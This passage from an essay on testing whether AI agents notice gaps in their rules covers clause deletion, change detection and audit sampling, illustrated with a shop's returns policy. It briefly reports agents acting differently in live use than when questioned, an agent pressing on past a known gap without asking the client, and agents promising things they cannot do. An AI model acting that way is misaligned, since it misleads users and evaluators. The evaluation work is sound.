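A panel-labelled test usually describes a case and asks the model to choose between acting and asking. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that when a written rule stated when to ask, models chose correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. It also found signs that models are more cautious when they answer such questions than when they have tools and must act. A shop agent may therefore answer "not covered" in an interview about the daughter's request and then issue the refund in a live conversation, so the shop should test it in live conversations.

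### Deleting a clause

It takes less work to create gaps on purpose. The tester removes a norm that decides a case and checks whether the agent reports that no remaining norm settles it. Because the tester made the gap, there should be no dispute about the label.

Removing a norm does not always create a gap, as the shop's norms show. If the tester removes norm 1, no norm deals with the unopened lamp on day 12, and the agent should report this. If the tester instead removes norm 3, norm 1 still permits the return of the unopened cheese, so the deletion turns a conflict into a misfire. An agent that accepts the cheese has read the shortened text correctly, but a tester who expected "not covered" would mark it wrong.

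The tester therefore has to check that the full text settles the case, that the shortened text doesn't, and that removing an unrelated norm makes no difference. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, uses this comparison to check its answer key. A judge model receives the policy's rules, the case and the official answer. It decides whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or concerns something they don't cover, and lists the rules that the answer needs. The researchers then remove those rules, or random ones as a control. In one task the official answer followed from the policy in 98% of cases, and in another in only 68%. Some of the failures may be the judge's mistakes, since it sees the official answer and can find reasons for it afterwards.

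*AgentAbstain* (2026) does not score an agent as having abstained if it acts first and adds a warning afterwards.

#### Runs without the rule

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, ran a control close to a deletion test. Their tasks combine a goal with an arbitrary rule about how to reach it. In one, the agent must rewrite customers' notification drafts, following a rule that specifies an odd use of capital letters. The researchers gave three models 54 of the tasks with only the goal. The models succeeded in 2.7% to 8.1% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 5.4% of the computer tasks without the rule and 67.6% of the same tasks with the rule in writing.

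The percentages correspond to six successful runs, and all six were lucky guesses. In one task, the agent had to merge conflicting records, and the workspace contained a file of timestamps. All three models kept the newer value of each field, which happened to be the rule. In another task, a model had to add shortcuts to conversations and chose the ones with the most unread messages. These sensible guesses would look the same to a user as informed decisions.

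The other runs are less informative. A program checked the final state of each task, and nobody scored whether an agent reported a missing rule, so the failures may include both bad guesses and justified questions. Agents also probably shouldn't ask in every one of these tasks. A request to open one safe cell on a Minesweeper board seems complete without a rule about which cell, and an agent that asked would be annoying. A fair deletion test needs cases where a competent person would notice that a rule is missing.

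#### Deletions that somebody scored

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, directly tested whether a model notices what a specification leaves out. They deleted 484 conditions from 100 documents that specify software, such as how to score unanswered questions in a test of language models. They made sure that the remaining text was coherent and didn't reveal the deleted conditions. A model then received the shortened document and the finished software, and had to identify consequential behaviour that the document didn't specify. Two other models judged whether its findings matched the deleted conditions.

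The best of eight models, Kimi K3, reached an F1 score of 0.494 when it worked directly from the files and 0.558 with a tool that organized the code for it. The weakest scored 0.123 without the tool. The test is hard because a document can leave out many things and only some of them matter. But it is easier than the shop agent's job in one way, because the model can compare the document with finished software that contains the missing condition, while an agent that must notice a gap in its norms before it acts has nothing to compare them with.

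Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *τ^τ-Bench*, where AI agents had to build a customer-service agent from a business's records. In some tasks, 20 to 25 requirements were missing from the records and known only to a simulated client. The agents never asked the client more than four questions. Every question the researchers observed was prompted by something visible, either a contradiction in the records or a reference to a missing document. Even with such a cue, one agent searched three times for a memo that the records cited, decided that the gap was "inherent to the task", and carried on without asking the client, who would have supplied the missing figure of $2,500.

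This suggests that how a tester deletes a clause strongly affects the result. If the shop removes norm 3 but leaves "see norm 3" in another sentence, the agent can follow that reference and find that the norm is missing. It would have no such clue if nobody had ever written the norm.

Test questions sometimes leave out a needed rule by accident. Xiao and Cai found a tax question that supplied an extract from the law without the table of tax rates. The official answer is correct under the full law, but a model that reported the missing table would have been marked wrong.

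### Changing the world partway through

Panels and deletions test one case at a time, but some gaps arise from a lasting change in circumstances, as when the shop switches to a careless courier and broken deliveries become common. To test for this, an evaluator runs the agent in a stable setting, introduces a lasting change without telling it when, and records when it raises an alarm.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, organized its SAIL-ON programme on AI in open worlds around tests of this type. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, uses the programme's two standard measures. The first is the percentage of trials in which the agent correctly detects the change. In the programme's usual scoring, this requires at least one alarm after the change and none before it. The second is detection delay, the average number of changed tasks the agent meets, up to and including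 the one on which it reports the change.

Even a low false-alarm rate can greatly reduce the percentage of correctly detected trials. Suppose the shop processes 50 ordinary returns before the courier changes, and the detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each. It gets through all 50 without a false alarm in only 61% of trials, so its score can't exceed 61%, however well it detects the change. At 10% per return, the maximum is 0.5%. A detector for lasting changes should therefore wait for several odd cases before it raises an alarm, although this delays detection.

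Experiments outside the programme show the same trade-off. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the settings that detected a change earliest also raised substantially more false alarms before the change. In one test in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the detector that best distinguished changed situations from unchanged ones had an AUROC of 0.697 and took 322.8 steps on average to raise an alarm. The fastest detector took 72.6 steps, but its AUROC was 0.533, barely better than guessing.

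An average delay can also make a detector that misses changes look better than it is, if researchers compute it only over the runs in which the detector raised an alarm. Suppose one detector finds the new courier in all ten trials, after 30 returns on average, and another finds it in only four of ten, after 10 returns on average. The second has the shorter delay but missed the courier in six trials, so its delay means little without the number of changes it found.

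A score can also reflect how bad each outcome is. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) applies the programme's ideas to a simulated mission. An agent gets 0 if the mission fails, 1 if it succeeds, and 0.5 if it recognizes that something is new but understands it only well enough to abort. An agent therefore gets the best expected score by aborting when it thinks failure is more than 50% likely. The shop, with its threshold of 2%, would need a much more cautious agent than this score rewards.

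A change does not always create a gap in the norms, so if the detector raised an alarm when the shop started accepting Swiss francs, the alarm would be correct by the programme's measures but useless to the staff.

### Gaps that nobody imagined

Whoever builds a test decides which gaps it contains. If the people who wrote the countersigns for norm 2 also write the test cases, most of the cases will involve kettles that arrive broken, and the detector will do well on them. Suppose the staff thought of the kinds of gap that make up half of the shop's real gaps. If the detector catches 90% of those and 30% of the rest, it will score 90% on the test but catch only 60% of the real gaps.

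*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes tasks impossible by removing a tool that the agent needs, then checks whether the agent stops. The researchers confirmed that the removed tool was necessary in 94.7% of cases. They point out that this figure doesn't show how many necessary tools they overlooked, because they make no test for a tool they overlook. To find out, other people would have to list the necessary tools without seeing the researchers' list.

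A test may also give a detector facts that it won't have in use. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that no checker can catch a violation if a fact it needs is missing from its data, and that the paper's own test was built to include all such facts. The shop's returns form may leave some of them out.

Clause deletion has a narrower limitation. It can only remove norms that somebody wrote, so it could never have produced the daughter's request, since there was no norm about heirs to delete. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty. They placed every requirement either in the records or with the client so that they could grade the results, and they write that noticing holes in a specification is part of the job but that they do not measure it.

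Gaps that came to light in real use make a better test. Sun and colleagues built one from 100 programming sessions in which a user had objected to something an AI had done. A model received the session up to that point and had to identify the decision that needed checking. The best model's answers scored an average of 0.518 out of 1 for agreement with the decision the user had objected to. The shop could do the same with complaints, and should use ones that came in after it wrote its countersigns. But such a test contains only gaps that somebody objected to, so it would leave out the wedding coat.

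### Looking at what the detector let through

To estimate how many gaps the detector misses in daily use, somebody has to review a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Complaints and invented cases do not reveal this number.

The detector that flags 1,080 of the shop's 10,000 returns is right about 90 of them, which staff find in the ordinary course of their work. They don't know that 10 more uncovered cases lie among the 8,920 returns that passed. If they review 1,000 of these at random and find two uncovered cases, they would estimate that the detector missed 0.2% of 8,920, or about 18. That gives a hit rate of 90 out of 108, or 83%. Because the estimate is based on only two cases, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 64, and the hit rate anywhere from 58% to 98%.

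A detector may still miss many cases even if a sample contains no misses. If a random sample of n cases contains none, the true proportion of misses is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a sample of 500, that limit is 0.6%, which allows for about 54 misses and a hit rate of only 63%.

A detector is much easier to test where failures are common. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of AI agents that promise things they cannot do, compared its automatic detector with 400 human labels. Of the responses the detector flagged, 94% were real failures, but it found only 69% of all failures, so every 100 flags correspond to about 136 failures. Such failures occurred in roughly a third of responses or more, so the 400 labels included plenty of them. Among 400 random returns in the shop, about four would be uncovered.

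The shop can find more misses with the same number of reviews by sampling unevenly. It might review one in five refusals under norm 2, where it expects misfires, and one in fifty of all other cases, then count each miss as 5 or 50, depending on its group, to estimate the total. It should still review some of the second group, because that group would include the wedding coat and any cases the staff haven't thought of.

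The reviewers shouldn't know which cases the detector flagged, because people who know that a case has passed tend to look for reasons why it should have. The shop can prevent this by mixing some flagged cases into the pile. The reviewers also need the customer's message, where the customer may have mentioned the broken spout, because the log records only that norm 2 applied. The sample still measures only the misses that a careful person can recognize from the record. If the coat came back spotless and the customer never mentioned the wedding, reviewers will count the case as a correct pass in every sample.
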